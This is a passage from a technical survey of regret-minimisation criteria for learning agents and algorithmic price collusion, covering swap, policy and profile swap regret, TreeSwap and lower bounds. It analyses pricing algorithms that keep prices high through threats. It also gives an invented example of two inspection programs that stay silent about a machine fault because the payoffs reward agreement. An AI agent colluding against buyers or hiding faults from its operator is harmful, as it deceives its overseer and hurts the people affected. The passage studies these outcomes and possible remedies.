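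Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, found a forecaster that needs about $d^{1/\epsilon^2}$ rounds, again up to constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. For any fixed accuracy, this grows only as a power of the number of outcomes. Each day the forecaster picks at random one of roughly $(\log d)/\epsilon^2$ simpler forecasters, each of which uses the average outcome over a recent window of a different length as its forecast.

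The method works because an average over a long window is badly wrong only if outcomes differ a lot from one part of the window to the next. Each part is then more predictable than the whole, so a shorter window does better. Outcomes may also shift within those parts, but predictability cannot increase indefinitely, because the uncertainty about $d$ possible outcomes is at most $\log d$. Most window lengths must therefore give good forecasts.

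For a single rival with 15 prices, the new method is no improvement. At an error of 10%, and ignoring the constants, the old formula gives $10^{15}$ rounds and the new one about $10^{118}$. The new formula gives the smaller number only when there are more than roughly 240 outcomes, which could happen with several rivals. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to many other kinds of forecast. It also proves that when there are enough outcomes, the number of rounds must grow exponentially with a power of $1/\epsilon$, so any algorithm needs a very large number of rounds to reach high accuracy.

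Algorithms that directly minimise swap regret avoid this computation because they do not forecast the rival's actions. The Blum–Mansour construction runs one copy of an external-regret algorithm for each of the seller's own prices, so a seller with 15 prices needs 15 copies rather than nearly two million. Adding rivals does not change this number, but it makes the forecasting problem much larger.

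A forecaster can take the same shortcut. The proof that calibration gives low swap regret only requires the forecasts to be right on average over all the days that share a best response. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore require calibration only over these groups of days, so the number of rounds needed depends on how many actions the agent has. But the groups depend on the agent's payoffs, so the same forecaster no longer works for every agent.

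Roth and Shi tried to keep the universal guarantee with many outcomes. Their forecaster gives any agent that responds smoothly and has no more than a known number of actions a swap regret of about $T^{2/3}$, without needing an exponential number of rounds. Its computing time still grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. The developer of a single pricing agent usually knows the agent's costs and list of prices, so they have little reason to spend that much computing time on forecasts that would suit any agent.

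## The case that no regret criterion is enough

External regret, swap regret and calibration all test an agent's own record, using only the payoffs of the stage game. An agent can pass all three tests and still take part in harmful coordination. Its rival may fail them, and its owner may earn more by switching to an algorithm that fails them. An agent that plans ahead may have good reason to give up profit today, but doing so counts as a mistake under these tests. In some games the harmful outcome is an equilibrium of the stage game, so agents that pass the tests can stay there indefinitely.

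### One complying seller

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study a market with two sellers. Only one, the learner, uses an algorithm with low external regret, which may also have low swap regret. Its rival draws a price from the same distribution every day, whatever the learner does. The sellers have no costs and choose among $k$ evenly spaced prices from $1/k$ to 1, where $k$ is at least 20. The cheaper seller takes the whole market, and a tie splits it. Buyers will buy at any of these prices, so a monopolist would charge 1, but in equilibrium neither seller charges more than $2/k$.

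Against such a rival, the learner settles on the price that earns the most on average. Suppose the rival chooses each price with equal probability. On a fine grid, the learner's best price is about 1/2, which wins the sale half the time and earns 1/4 a day. The rival makes the sale whenever its own price is below 1/2, and earns 1/8 a day. Buyers pay 3/8 on average, although the competitive price is close to zero. The learner has no regret of any kind, because if it had charged less, it would have lost more from the lower price than it gained from extra sales.

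The theorem covers every rival that earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random in this way, including one that reacts to the learner. Such a rival earns at least 6/625 a day, about 1% of the monopoly profit. The learner profits too. If the rival earns $c$ a day on average, it must charge at least $c/2$ on at least a fraction $c/2$ of days. If the learner had always charged $c/2$, it would have won at least half of the sale on those days and earned at least $c^2/8$ a day on average over all days. A learner with no external regret must earn at least that much.

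These guaranteed amounts are tiny, but a rival that chooses its distribution well does much better. Suppose its price exceeds $p$ with probability $U/p$ for every $p$ from $U$ up to 1, and equals 1 with the remaining probability $U$. The learner then earns $U$ at every price in this range, and a very small adjustment makes it prefer a price just below 1. The rival wins the sale on all the days when it charges less than that, and earns

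$$\int_U^1 p\cdot\frac{U}{p^2}\,dp = U\ln\frac{1}{U}$$

This is largest when $U = 1/e$. Each seller then earns about 37% of the monopoly profit, and buyers pay about 0.74. The rival sells nothing on the 37% of days when it charges 1, but charging 1 on those days keeps the learner's price high. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found nearly the same figures when they computed the best distribution for grids of up to 200 prices.

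If the learner has low swap regret, the two algorithms are in equilibrium, because neither owner can gain much by switching to a different one. The rival already earns the Stackelberg value, which is the most any strategy can earn against such a learner. The rival never reacts to the learner's prices, so the learner can do no better than charge the best price in every round, and it does so in all but a vanishing share of them. The learner's resistance to manipulation therefore helps to keep the high prices stable.

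In this pair, the rival cannot threaten anyone because it ignores what the learner does, and each seller is earning as much as it can given the other's algorithm. Their high prices therefore fit neither category used by the many economists who reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that depend on threats and attribute other high prices to sellers who have failed to optimise.

Hartline would reply that the rival is not behaving competitively. If it had charged slightly less than the learner every day, it would have earned nearly 1 against the learner's recorded prices, so its external regret is about 0.63 a day. A rule that applied to both sellers would catch it. This is a good answer for a regulator who can test every seller, but it does not help a developer who controls one agent and wants to be sure it will not contribute to high prices.

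### Why a few complying sellers can lower prices

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) reports a result that seems to contradict this one. In the same kind of market, $N$ sellers use AI agents that keep the price at the monopoly level of 1 by threatening one another. One seller then stops using its agent and sets prices by hand, which the paper models as play with low external regret. If this seller was earning no more than the median seller, the price falls to at most a constant multiple of $(1+\ln N)/N$.

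The reason is easiest to see when the lowest earner leaves. The sellers' profits add up to at most 1, so this seller was earning at most $1/N$. The agents' strategies formed an equilibrium, so it cannot earn more after leaving. Since it has no regret, no fixed price $p$ would have earned more than $1/N$ either. The lowest price among the other sellers can therefore exceed $p$ with probability at most $1/(Np)$, and averaging over all prices gives

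$$\int_0^1 \min\!\left(1,\frac{1}{Np}\right)dp = \frac{1+\ln N}{N}$$

With ten sellers this limit is 0.33, and with a hundred it is 0.06.

The price need not fall to the competitive level. Suppose every seller charges 1 until someone undercuts, and about $1/N$ from then on. A seller that undercuts earns more for one day, but after that it can earn no more than the $1/N$ it earned before, so the threat is enough to deter undercutting. A seller with low regret soon undercuts anyway, and then learns to charge just below $1/N$. Collina and colleagues also construct a subtler threat, using a distribution much like the one in the two-seller example, that keeps the price close to the limit.

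The two results are compatible. With two sellers, the limit is 0.85, above the 0.74 that buyers pay in the earlier example. In larger markets, each seller gets a smaller share of the collusive profit, so the threat that keeps a seller from leaving has to hold it to a smaller profit. Collina and colleagues also start from full collusion and study how far the price falls, while Arunachaleswaran and colleagues start from competition and study how far one seller can raise it.

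The fall in price also depends on the remaining agents keeping their earlier strategies. If they can form a new equilibrium once they know which seller has left, Collina and colleagues show that the price can stay near 1 however many sellers there are, because the agents no longer need to hold down the profit of the seller that left. The price can also stay high if the highest earner leaves. In their example, the top seller was already charging one step below 1 and making every sale, while threats kept the others at 1, so it continues to charge the same price when it switches to low-regret play.

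Several complying sellers limit the price more reliably. If $M$ sellers have low external regret, the price is at most $M/e^{M-1}$, whatever the other sellers do. The same bound applies to joint profit in a market with only those $M$ sellers.

Two sellers that comply by keeping swap regret low are enough to make the price competitive in this market. The undercutting argument from the five-price market applies to those two whatever the other sellers charge, so neither can keep charging more than a competitive price without incurring swap regret, unless buyers already pay a competitive price. Partial compliance is therefore a serious objection when only one seller complies, but a much weaker one once a second does, at least where the sellers offer the same product at the same cost.

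### Owners who gain by switching

Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, ask whether owners would choose algorithms with low swap regret without being required to. They treat the choice as a game in which two owners each pick an algorithm before the first round and keep it to the end. Choosing low swap regret is stable if, when both owners do so, neither could earn substantially more by picking a different algorithm while the other's choice stayed the same.

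In the five-price market, it is not stable for both sellers to have low swap regret. They end up charging 2 and earning 1 a day each. If one owner switches to charging 6 on a random third of days and 2 on the rest, that owner earns 4/3 a day and the other seller earns 5/3, the same as when the other seller used multiplicative weights. Each owner would therefore prefer that the other switch, but would rather switch than leave both at the competitive price.

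The general test compares the payoff each owner gets by keeping its algorithm, which is its payoff in whatever correlated equilibrium the two algorithms reach, with the most it can secure by abandoning the algorithm, which is its Stackelberg value. Brown and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the payoffs, some pair of low-swap-regret algorithms is stable if and only if the game has a correlated equilibrium that gives both players their Stackelberg values. Every such pair is stable only if all the correlated equilibria give both players these values. A computer can check both conditions efficiently.

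Even the weaker condition rarely holds in games without a pure Nash equilibrium, one in which neither player randomises. If a correlated equilibrium gives a player its Stackelberg value, it must be a mixture of that player's best commitments and the replies to them. In almost all games (with probability 1 after adding a small random amount to every payoff), each player has only one best commitment with one reply, so the two players must have the same Stackelberg outcome. In that outcome, each player's strategy is a reply to the other's commitment. A reply is a single action, so neither player randomises and the outcome is a pure Nash equilibrium.

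Zero-sum games are an exception. Rock-paper-scissors has no pure Nash equilibrium, but a player gains nothing by announcing a strategy in advance, so neither owner has a reason to stop complying. Pricing games often have a pure equilibrium, but the five-price market shows that this is not enough to make compliance stable.

Brown and colleagues also found games in which a player facing an opponent with low swap regret never earns less, and sometimes earns more, by switching from an algorithm with low swap regret to one that guarantees only low external regret. The stronger guarantee can therefore leave an agent with less money. This happens because the guarantee compares the agent's earnings with what other actions would have earned against the same opposing moves, but the opponent would have moved differently against a different algorithm.

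An owner who doesn't know enough about the other player's payoffs to work out the best commitment can find it more easily if that player has low swap regret. To find out how a learner replies to a strategy, the owner has to play that strategy until the learner adapts. A mean-based learner averages over its whole past, so each new trial may have to last long enough to outweigh all the earlier ones. Brown and colleagues construct games in which the number of rounds needed to find a nearly optimal commitment against one such learner grows exponentially with the number of actions, but against any learner with low swap regret it grows only as a power of that number.

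The defenders' best reply is that a rule against collusion doesn't have to benefit those it binds. Cartels are profitable too, and the law forbids them for that reason. Hartline asks only that a seller be able to comply by itself, whatever its rivals do. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, suggest making compliance more attractive by giving legal protection to algorithms that pass a test of their record. This reply seems sufficient where somebody enforces the criterion, but the results of Brown and colleagues suggest that voluntary compliance will often not last.

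### Agents that value the future

Because the regret measures hold the rival's past moves fixed, an agent that plans for the rival's reactions can appear to be making mistakes.

Suppose a rival in the five-price market charges 6 until the seller charges less, and 2 every day after that. A seller that charges 6 every day earns 3 per day. The table shows what each fixed price would have earned per day, both against the rival's recorded prices and in the long run, once the rival had reacted.

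| Price charged every day | Against the recorded prices | After the rival reacts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |

Judged by the first column, the seller should have charged 5, and its external and swap regret are both 2 a day. But charging 5 would have earned 5 once and at most 1 a day afterwards. For an agent that weights tomorrow's profit at 0.95 of today's, as the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues did, staying at 6 is worth 60 and undercutting is worth at most 24. The agent would stay at 6 for any weight above one half.

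Nisan and Zerah attribute the collusion of Q-learning programs to such foresight. They compare it to the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one sweet now or two after a wait. A Q-learner may never discover a threat like this one, or may misjudge it, but its objective does not require it to avoid regret.

Policy regret is an attempt to count these reactions. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines it as a comparison with the best fixed policy, given the responses that this policy would have induced. Let $u_t(a^1,\dots,a^t)$ be the agent's payoff in round $t$, which now depends on all its actions so far because the rival may have reacted to them. For fixed actions, the average policy regret is

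$$R_{\text{policy}} = \max_{a}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(u_t(a,\dots,a)-u_t(a^1,\dots,a^t)\bigr)$$

External regret would use $u_t(a^1,\dots,a^{t-1},a)$ as the first term, changing the action in round $t$ and leaving everything before it as it was.

In the table, the seller that always charges 6 has no policy regret. A seller that undercut on the first day and has charged 2 ever since has almost no external regret over a long run, but its policy regret is about 2 a day. Training an agent to minimise policy regret against this rival would therefore train it to collude.

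Low external regret and low policy regret can even be incompatible. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes an environment where an agent earns 1/2 for repeating an action it played in both of the last two rounds. Switching after playing the same action twice earns 1, but whenever the last two actions differ, the next round earns nothing. The best plan is never to switch, which earns 1/2 a round. But switching would have earned 1 in any given round, so this plan has an external regret of 1/2 a round. The agent can only have low external regret by earning almost nothing, which means high policy regret.

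This conflict disappears when the agent's opponent is an ordinary learner such as multiplicative weights or Exp3, which changes its behaviour only slightly in response to the last few rounds. Arora and colleagues prove that when two such algorithms with low external regret face each other, both also have low policy regret, provided policy regret counts reactions only to a limited number of recent rounds. But they also show that the outcomes without policy regret include every coarse correlated equilibrium and some other outcomes. Low policy regret would therefore still allow the pattern of sixes and twos that low external regret allows.

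Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, object that comparing an agent with a single fixed action is too restrictive. Their measure, repeated policy regret, compares the agent with strategies that can respond to the history of play and change over time. No algorithm can keep this regret low against every opponent, because an opponent could let the agent's first move decide everything that follows, leaving no chance to try another. Liu and colleagues therefore limit how much the players' strategies depend on the distant past and how much the comparison strategies vary. In their experiments, agents that minimised versions of this measure reached more cooperative outcomes with higher payoffs in games such as the stag hunt, where two hunters do best by cooperating but each takes a risk by doing so.

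Defenders of swap regret would say that it ignores the rival's reactions by design. High prices that depend on threats may be an equilibrium of the repeated game, but they are not an equilibrium of the stage game, and Hartline calls them "definitely not competitive". A criterion that permitted high prices because a seller feared a price war would permit much of what economists mean by collusion.

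This reply is convincing for price competition as long as today's price affects future profits only through rivals' reactions, but less so for a seller that keeps its price low to win regular customers. Such a seller gives up profit today and would show regret, even though its buyers benefit. The reply also leaves developers with a practical problem, because requiring low regret rules out some of the planning they might want a far-sighted agent to do.

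### Harmful equilibria and useful cooperation

Regret criteria push agents towards the equilibria of the stage game. In the pricing examples these equilibria are mostly good for buyers, but other games have equilibria that harm people outside the game.

Suppose an operator uses two programs to inspect a machine that has a fault. Each program can report the fault or stay silent. The operator pays each of them 2 if they agree, minus 1 for the cost of checking when both report a fault, and pays nothing if they disagree. (The example is invented.)

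| | Other stays silent | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Report | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both programs always stay silent, each earns 2 a round. A program that reported while the other stayed silent would have earned nothing, so both have zero external regret and zero swap regret. Each can forecast the other's silence with perfect calibration and best-respond to the forecast. Neither action is dominated. Policy regret doesn't rule out this outcome either, because a program that always reported could at best have led the other to report too, and earned 1. The people who rely on the machine bear the harm, but the payoffs don't include their losses.

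It is also an equilibrium for both programs to report, but ordinary learning is more likely to lead to silence. If two copies of multiplicative weights start with equal weights, each faces a partner that stays silent half the time. Silence then earns 1 on average and reporting earns 1/2, so both copies shift towards silence.

A designer could also choose silence deliberately without giving up any guarantee. Brown and colleagues prove that every correlated equilibrium of a game has a pair of algorithms that converge to it when they play each other and still have low swap regret against any other opponent. These algorithms follow an agreed schedule and fall back on a standard low-swap-regret algorithm, much as the scheduled pricing programs fall back on multiplicative weights. In a market with several equilibrium prices, sellers could use this construction to settle on the highest one.

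A stricter criterion might exclude some of these outcomes by forbidding agents from profiting from anything they learn about one another from their shared history. Hartline and colleagues call a correlated equilibrium "information-value-free" if each player could have earned at least as much with some fixed action. They prove that learning cannot generally reach such equilibria. For any algorithm with low swap regret, they construct games in which play against common learners, including multiplicative weights, stays a fixed distance from all information-value-free equilibria.

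The proof relies on the fact that a learner with low swap regret must sometimes do better than every fixed action. Suppose conditions change halfway through 1,000 rounds. Action 1 has a payoff of 0.5 per round in the first half and −1 in the second, action 2 has a payoff of −1 and then 1, and action 3 always has a payoff of 0. The learner has to play action 1 for nearly all of the first half, because conditions might never change, and it earns about 250. In the second half, it can play action 1 for at most about 250 rounds. Beyond that, it would have done better by playing action 3 every time it played action 1. It must play action 2 in the remaining rounds, because action 2 has a higher payoff than action 3 there. Its total is therefore at least about 250, while no fixed action would have earned more than 0.

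Hartline and colleagues conclude that laws should not ban all implicit exchange of information between pricing algorithms, because that would ban the kind of learning that leads to competitive prices. They propose judging algorithms by their results. Even the stricter criterion would make no difference for the inspection programs, because silence is a Nash equilibrium that uses no information.

Low regret can also prevent cooperation that would be good for everyone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. In Liu and colleagues' version of the game, two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 each per round, while mutual defection pays each player 0.2. Both tit-for-tat players have external regret,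 because each would have earned more by defecting in every round against the other's recorded moves, which were all cooperative. Any agents whose external regret vanishes must end up defecting in almost every round.

Among sellers, the criterion is meant to rule out cooperation, because that cooperation harms buyers. Nisan and Zerah point out that cooperation between agents is desirable in other settings, such as autonomous navigation and network routing. The criterion cannot distinguish harmful cooperation from desirable cooperation, since it uses only the agents' own payoffs. Its defenders offer it as a definition of competitive behaviour in markets, and if it is understood that way, the prisoner's dilemma is an argument against using it outside markets.

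The operator may be able to prevent a harmful equilibrium by changing the payoffs. If the operator pays 3 to a program that reports the fault while the other stays silent, reporting earns more than silence whatever the other program does. Any two agents with low external regret will then almost always report. The new payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which both programs would be better off if both stayed silent, but low regret prevents them from doing so. This works only if someone who controls the payoffs knows in advance which outcome is harmful.

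## What low swap regret costs in rounds, computation and feedback

The number of rounds needed for low swap regret can grow in proportion to the number of actions available to the agent, whereas low external regret takes few rounds even when there are very many actions. For a seller with 15 prices, the difference is a few weeks. If an agent has an enormous number of possible actions, its developer may be unable to achieve low swap regret, even after accepting it as the right objective.

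### Rounds needed with full feedback

Let $N$ be the number of actions and $\epsilon$ the regret per round the developer will tolerate, as a share of the highest possible payoff. With full feedback, multiplicative weights brings external regret down to $\epsilon$ in about $(\log N)/\epsilon^2$ rounds. The Blum–Mansour construction divides the feedback among $N$ copies of such an algorithm. If the agent uses all its actions equally often, each copy receives $1/N$ of the feedback, so the agent needs about $N$ times as many rounds to bring swap regret down to $\epsilon$.

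With 15 prices and an error of 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, low external regret takes about 270 rounds and low swap regret about 4,100. At one price change every ten minutes, that is about two days for external regret and four weeks for swap regret. With a million actions, external regret takes about 1,400 rounds and swap regret about 1.4 billion, which would last 26,000 years at the same rate.

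A guarantee that allows an error much larger than 0.1 would be of little use to a regulator. In the five-price market, where the highest possible payoff is 5, the pattern of sixes and twos has a swap regret of 2/3 a day, or 0.13 of the highest payoff. Two sellers who charged 6 every day would have a swap regret of 0.4 on the same scale. A guarantee of 0.5 would therefore permit both.

Some payoff structures make low swap regret easier to achieve. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) shows that when actions are points on a line and losses are convex functions of the action, a learner can keep total swap regret to about $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, however many actions there are. The equivalent condition for a seller is that its profit is a concave function of its own price. This holds under linear demand, but not when the cheaper seller takes the whole market, because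 a seller's profit then drops to zero as soon as its price passes its rival's.

### Learners that change at different speeds

Before 2023, every known algorithm needed at least about $N$ rounds, and Blum and Mansour had asked whether a faster one was possible. Dagan and colleagues found one, TreeSwap. Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, independently found nearly the same algorithm.

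An agent that plays the same mix of actions in every round has no more swap regret than external regret, because each action in the mix faces the same average conditions and so has the same best replacement. But an agent has to change its mix to learn, and its swap regret can then exceed its external regret. TreeSwap addresses this by combining learners that change their mixes at different speeds.

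Suppose there are three levels of learners, each learner updates ten times, and the run lasts 1,000 rounds.

- The slow learner keeps each mix for 100 rounds.
- The middle learner keeps each mix for 10 rounds and starts afresh every 100 rounds.
- The fast learner changes its mix every round and starts afresh every 10 rounds.

Each learner is an ordinary external-regret algorithm that treats the average payoffs over one of its holding periods as a single round. In every round, the agent plays an equal blend of the three learners' current mixes. With $d$ levels and $M$ updates per learner, a run takes $M^d$ rounds. If each learner's external regret after $M$ updates is at most $\epsilon$, the agent's swap regret is at most $\epsilon + 1/d$.

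The proof compares each level with the best actions for blocks of different lengths. Let $R_i$ be the average payoff of the learners at level $i$, where level 0 is the slowest. Let $S_i$ be the average payoff from choosing the best action in hindsight for each block of $M^{d-i}$ rounds. In the example, $S_0$ uses one action for all 1,000 rounds, $S_1$ one for each 100, $S_2$ one for each 10 and $S_3$ one for each round.

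A learner at level $i$ runs for one block of $M^{d-i}$ rounds, so low external regret means that $S_i - R_i \le \epsilon$. It holds each mix for a shorter block of $M^{d-i-1}$ rounds, so no replacement rule could have raised its average payoff above $S_{i+1}$. The possible gain at level $i$ is therefore at most $S_{i+1}-R_i$, which is at most $S_{i+1}-S_i+\epsilon$. Averaging these limits over the levels cancels the intermediate values of $S$ and gives

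$$R_{\text{swap}} \;\le\; \epsilon + \frac{S_d-S_0}{d} \;\le\; \epsilon + \frac{1}{d}$$

The last step holds because payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so $S_d$ can exceed $S_0$ by at most 1. If the four values of $S$ in the example were 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the term $(S_d-S_0)/d$ would be 0.5/3, or about 0.17. Peng's forecaster for many outcomes relies on similar reasoning.

The number of actions affects only $M$, which has to be about $(\log N)/\epsilon^2$, but the exponent $d$ has to be about $1/\epsilon$. The table omits constants, including those in the exponent.

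| Algorithm | Rounds for error $\epsilon$ | 15 actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | A million actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Computation per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights (external regret) | $(\log N)/\epsilon^2$ | 270 | 1,400 | $N$ |
| Blum–Mansour (swap regret) | $(N\log N)/\epsilon^2$ | 4,100 | 1.4 billion | At least $N^2$ |
| TreeSwap (swap regret) | $((\log N)/\epsilon^2)^{1/\epsilon}$ | $10^{24}$ | $10^{31}$ | $N$ |

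Blum–Mansour needs more computation per round because it has to find the stationary distribution of an $N \times N$ matrix. That is trivial for 15 prices, but with a million actions the matrix has $10^{12}$ entries.

TreeSwap looks much worse once the constants are included. Peng and Rubinstein give an explicit count of $(16\ln N/\epsilon^2)^{2/\epsilon}$ rounds, which is about $10^{73}$ for 15 prices and an error of 0.1. Even at an error of 0.5, TreeSwap needs about 600 billion rounds for a million actions, while Blum–Mansour needs about 55 million. With $10^{100}$ actions and the same error, TreeSwap needs about $5\times10^{16}$ rounds and Blum–Mansour about $10^{103}$. By this count, TreeSwap needs fewer rounds than Blum–Mansour above some tens of billions of actions at an error of 0.5, but only above roughly $10^{107}$ actions at an error of 0.1.

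A pricing agent is therefore better off with Blum–Mansour. TreeSwap matters more as a proof that low swap regret is possible even for infinite sets of actions, as long as some algorithm achieves low external regret on them. This is because its bound does not depend directly on $N$. Dagan and colleagues mention games in which an agent's action is to choose all the parameters of a neural network.

TreeSwap's guarantee also applies to the mixes, not to the actions the agent draws from them. If the agent is judged on the actions it played, Blum and Mansour's lower bound of about $N/\epsilon^2$ rounds still holds. Suppose an agent with a million actions plays for 1,000 rounds and never repeats an action. In hindsight, each action could be replaced with whichever action would have scored highest in the one round it was played, so anyone auditing the record of play would find high swap regret even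 if the mixes had little.

### Why the cost is unavoidable

Dagan and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, bringing swap regret per round down to $\epsilon$ with $N$ actions takes either about $N/\epsilon^2$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, or a number of rounds exponential in a power of $1/\epsilon$. Peng and Rubinstein proved that with enough actions, swap regret after $T$ rounds is at least of order $1/\log T$ per round. At that rate, halving swap regret means squaring the number of rounds, while halving external regret takes four times as many.

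The adversary in Dagan and colleagues' proof uses a binary tree with one leaf for each round and visits the leaves from left to right. Every node is an action, and only one action earns a reward in each round. The adversary draws that action at random from the nodes on the path between the root and the current leaf, favouring those nearer the leaf. An agent that plays a node higher on the path would have earned more by playing the node below it. An agent that plays the leaf would often have done better with another node, but it could not have identified that node in advance.

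Once the path moves away from the lower node, that node stops paying, and the agent might try to cancel its regret by staying with the higher one. To prevent this, each node has a twin. Halfway through a node's time on the path, the adversary tosses a coin to decide whether the twin will replace it for good, so the agent does not know beforehand whether the node will keep paying.

The lower bound holds even when the adversary fixes all the payoffs before play begins and so cannot react to the agent. It limits what a developer can guarantee, but few markets would be as hostile as this adversary, and an algorithm may learn much faster in an ordinary one.

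### When the agent sees only its own payoff

Under bandit feedback, an agent has to try every action to learn its reward, so even low external regret takes about $N/\epsilon^2$ rounds. Blum and Mansour's bandit algorithm needs about $(N^3\log N)/\epsilon^2$ rounds for low swap regret. Later algorithms reduced this to $(N^2\log N)/\epsilon^2$, and the best known lower bound is $(N\log N)/\epsilon^2$.

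With 15 prices, an error of 0.1 and one price change every ten minutes, a seller needs about 1,500 rounds, or ten days, to reach low external regret, again ignoring constants. To reach low swap regret, it would need 17 years with Blum and Mansour's algorithm, or about 14 months with the later ones. If it can use a model of demand to work out what its other prices would have earned, it has full feedback and needs only four weeks.

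Dagan and colleagues also adapted TreeSwap to bandit feedback. In each round, the agent picks one level at random and draws its action from that level's mix. Low swap regret then takes about $N(\log N/\epsilon)^{1/\epsilon}$ rounds, up to a constant in the exponent. For any fixed error $\epsilon$, this is more than low external regret takes by only a power of $\log N$, because under bandit feedback both guarantees require the agent to try every action.

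When actions are combinations of simpler parts, the agent does not have to try them all. A shop that displays 10 of its 100 products has about $1.7\times10^{13}$ possible displays. If the payoff of a display is the sum of what its products earn, each observation also says something about every other display that shares a product with it. Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits*, use this to estimate the payoff of each part from the total. They pass the estimates to a set of learners that update at different speeds, as in TreeSwap. With $d$ parts, swap regret per round is at most about

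$$\frac{\log(d\log T)}{\log T}$$

This bound does not depend directly on the number of combinations, and the computation is efficient for several common problems, such as choosing a route through a network. But the bound shrinks very slowly. With 100 products and ignoring constants, it is 0.52 after a million rounds and 0.29 after a trillion. Kontogiannis and colleagues show that no algorithm can do fundamentally better unless its bound depends much more strongly on the number of combinations. Their guarantee also assumes that the payoffs are fixed in advance, so it does not cover rivals that react to what the agent does.

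### Games with many steps

In poker or bargaining, an agent makes several decisions in sequence. A plan specifies what the agent would do at every possible decision point, and swap regret treats each plan as one action. With 332 decision points and two options at each, there are about $10^{100}$ plans.

Low external regret is still practical to reach in these games. The standard algorithms learn separately at each decision point without listing the plans, so an error of 0.1 takes about 23,000 rounds in this example. If TreeSwap uses these algorithms as its learners, its rounds and computing time grow only as a power of the size of the game for any fixed error $\epsilon$. This was the first proof that approximate correlated equilibria of such games can be computed efficiently, which had long been an open question. However, the exponent is about $1/\epsilon$, so the method is practical only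 for very loose approximations.

It was unclear for a time whether the lower bound also applied to these games. The adversary in the proof must be able to reward one action and no other, whereas plans that share steps have related payoffs. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, include a proof that the difficulty remains, which first circulated in a short preprint in 2024. It represents the adversary's actions by random lists of plus and minus ones, which are so nearly unrelated that rewarding one hardly affects the others. If the agent's decision tree has $d$ end points, the number of rounds must in the worst case be at least about

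$$\exp\bigl(\min\{d^{1/14},\,\epsilon^{-1/6}\}\bigr)$$

with an unspecified constant in the exponent. This holds however much computing power the agent has. It rules out any algorithm whose rounds always grow only as a power of both $d$ and $1/\epsilon$, but it says little about a particular game. At an error of 0.1, the formula gives about four rounds if the constant is 1, while TreeSwap's explicit count for $10^{100}$ actions is about $10^{111}$. The true cost could lie anywhere in a very wide range.

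Computing a correlated equilibrium centrally may be no easier. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that in some broader classes of game, finding an approximate correlated equilibrium that has a short description is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. For games with many steps, the question is still open.

Switching to internal regret does not help. An agent that chooses uniformly at random among $10^{100}$ plans can play very poorly and still have almost no internal regret, because it hardly ever uses any one plan and so would gain almost nothing by replacing that plan with another.

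### Linear and profile swap regret

A more promising approach is to consider fewer replacement rules. In a game with many steps, we can describe a strategy by listing, for each end point of the agent's decision tree, the probability that the agent makes all the choices leading there. **Linear swap regret** allows only replacement rules that calculate the new list from the old one with a fixed linear formula. In a one-step game, these rules include every ordinary replacement rule, so linear swap regret equals swap regret.

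Pollatos and Marchesi (2026), in *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games*, give an example of a mistake that this measure detects. A student knows whether they are good or bad and sends a professor one of two signals. Each round, the student has a plan that assigns a signal to each type, with each signal drawn independently and with equal probability. The professor accepts whoever sends the signal planned for the good type, so a bad student gets in half the time, when the two planned signals match.

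Checking only the signal planned for the bad type reveals no mistake, because sending the opposite signal would also work half the time. But a bad student who always sent the signal planned for the good type would get in every time. This linear replacement would raise the student's average payoff from 3.5 to 5 a round.

If all agents have low linear swap regret, their play approaches what *Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games* (2024) calls a linear correlated equilibrium, in which no agent gains by any linear replacement. This condition is weaker than correlated equilibrium. Low linear swap regret also does not clearly protect an agent against an opponent who exploits how the agent learns.

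Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues designed **profile swap regret** to provide that protection (*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, 2025). They started from the fact that the same mixed strategy can correspond to different sets of plans. If an agent says yes to each of two questions half the time, its two answers might always match or always differ. A replacement rule for plans could give a different result in each case.

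Profile swap regret avoids the ambiguity by using only the average joint play over all rounds. This average can usually be split in many ways into pairs of one strategy for the agent and one for its opponent. For each split, the agent would gain some amount by best-responding to the opponent's strategy in every pair. Profile swap regret is the smallest such gain over all splits.

If profile swap regret is zero, the average play is a mixture of strategy pairs in which the agent is already best-responding, so the opponent can earn no more than its Stackelberg value, for the same reason as with ordinary swap regret. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also proved the converse, so in two-player games an algorithm resists manipulation if and only if it has low profile swap regret. Low profile swap regret does not guarantee a correlated equilibrium in the usual sense, because two such learners can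 reach outcomes that no mediator could produce by giving both of them recommendations.

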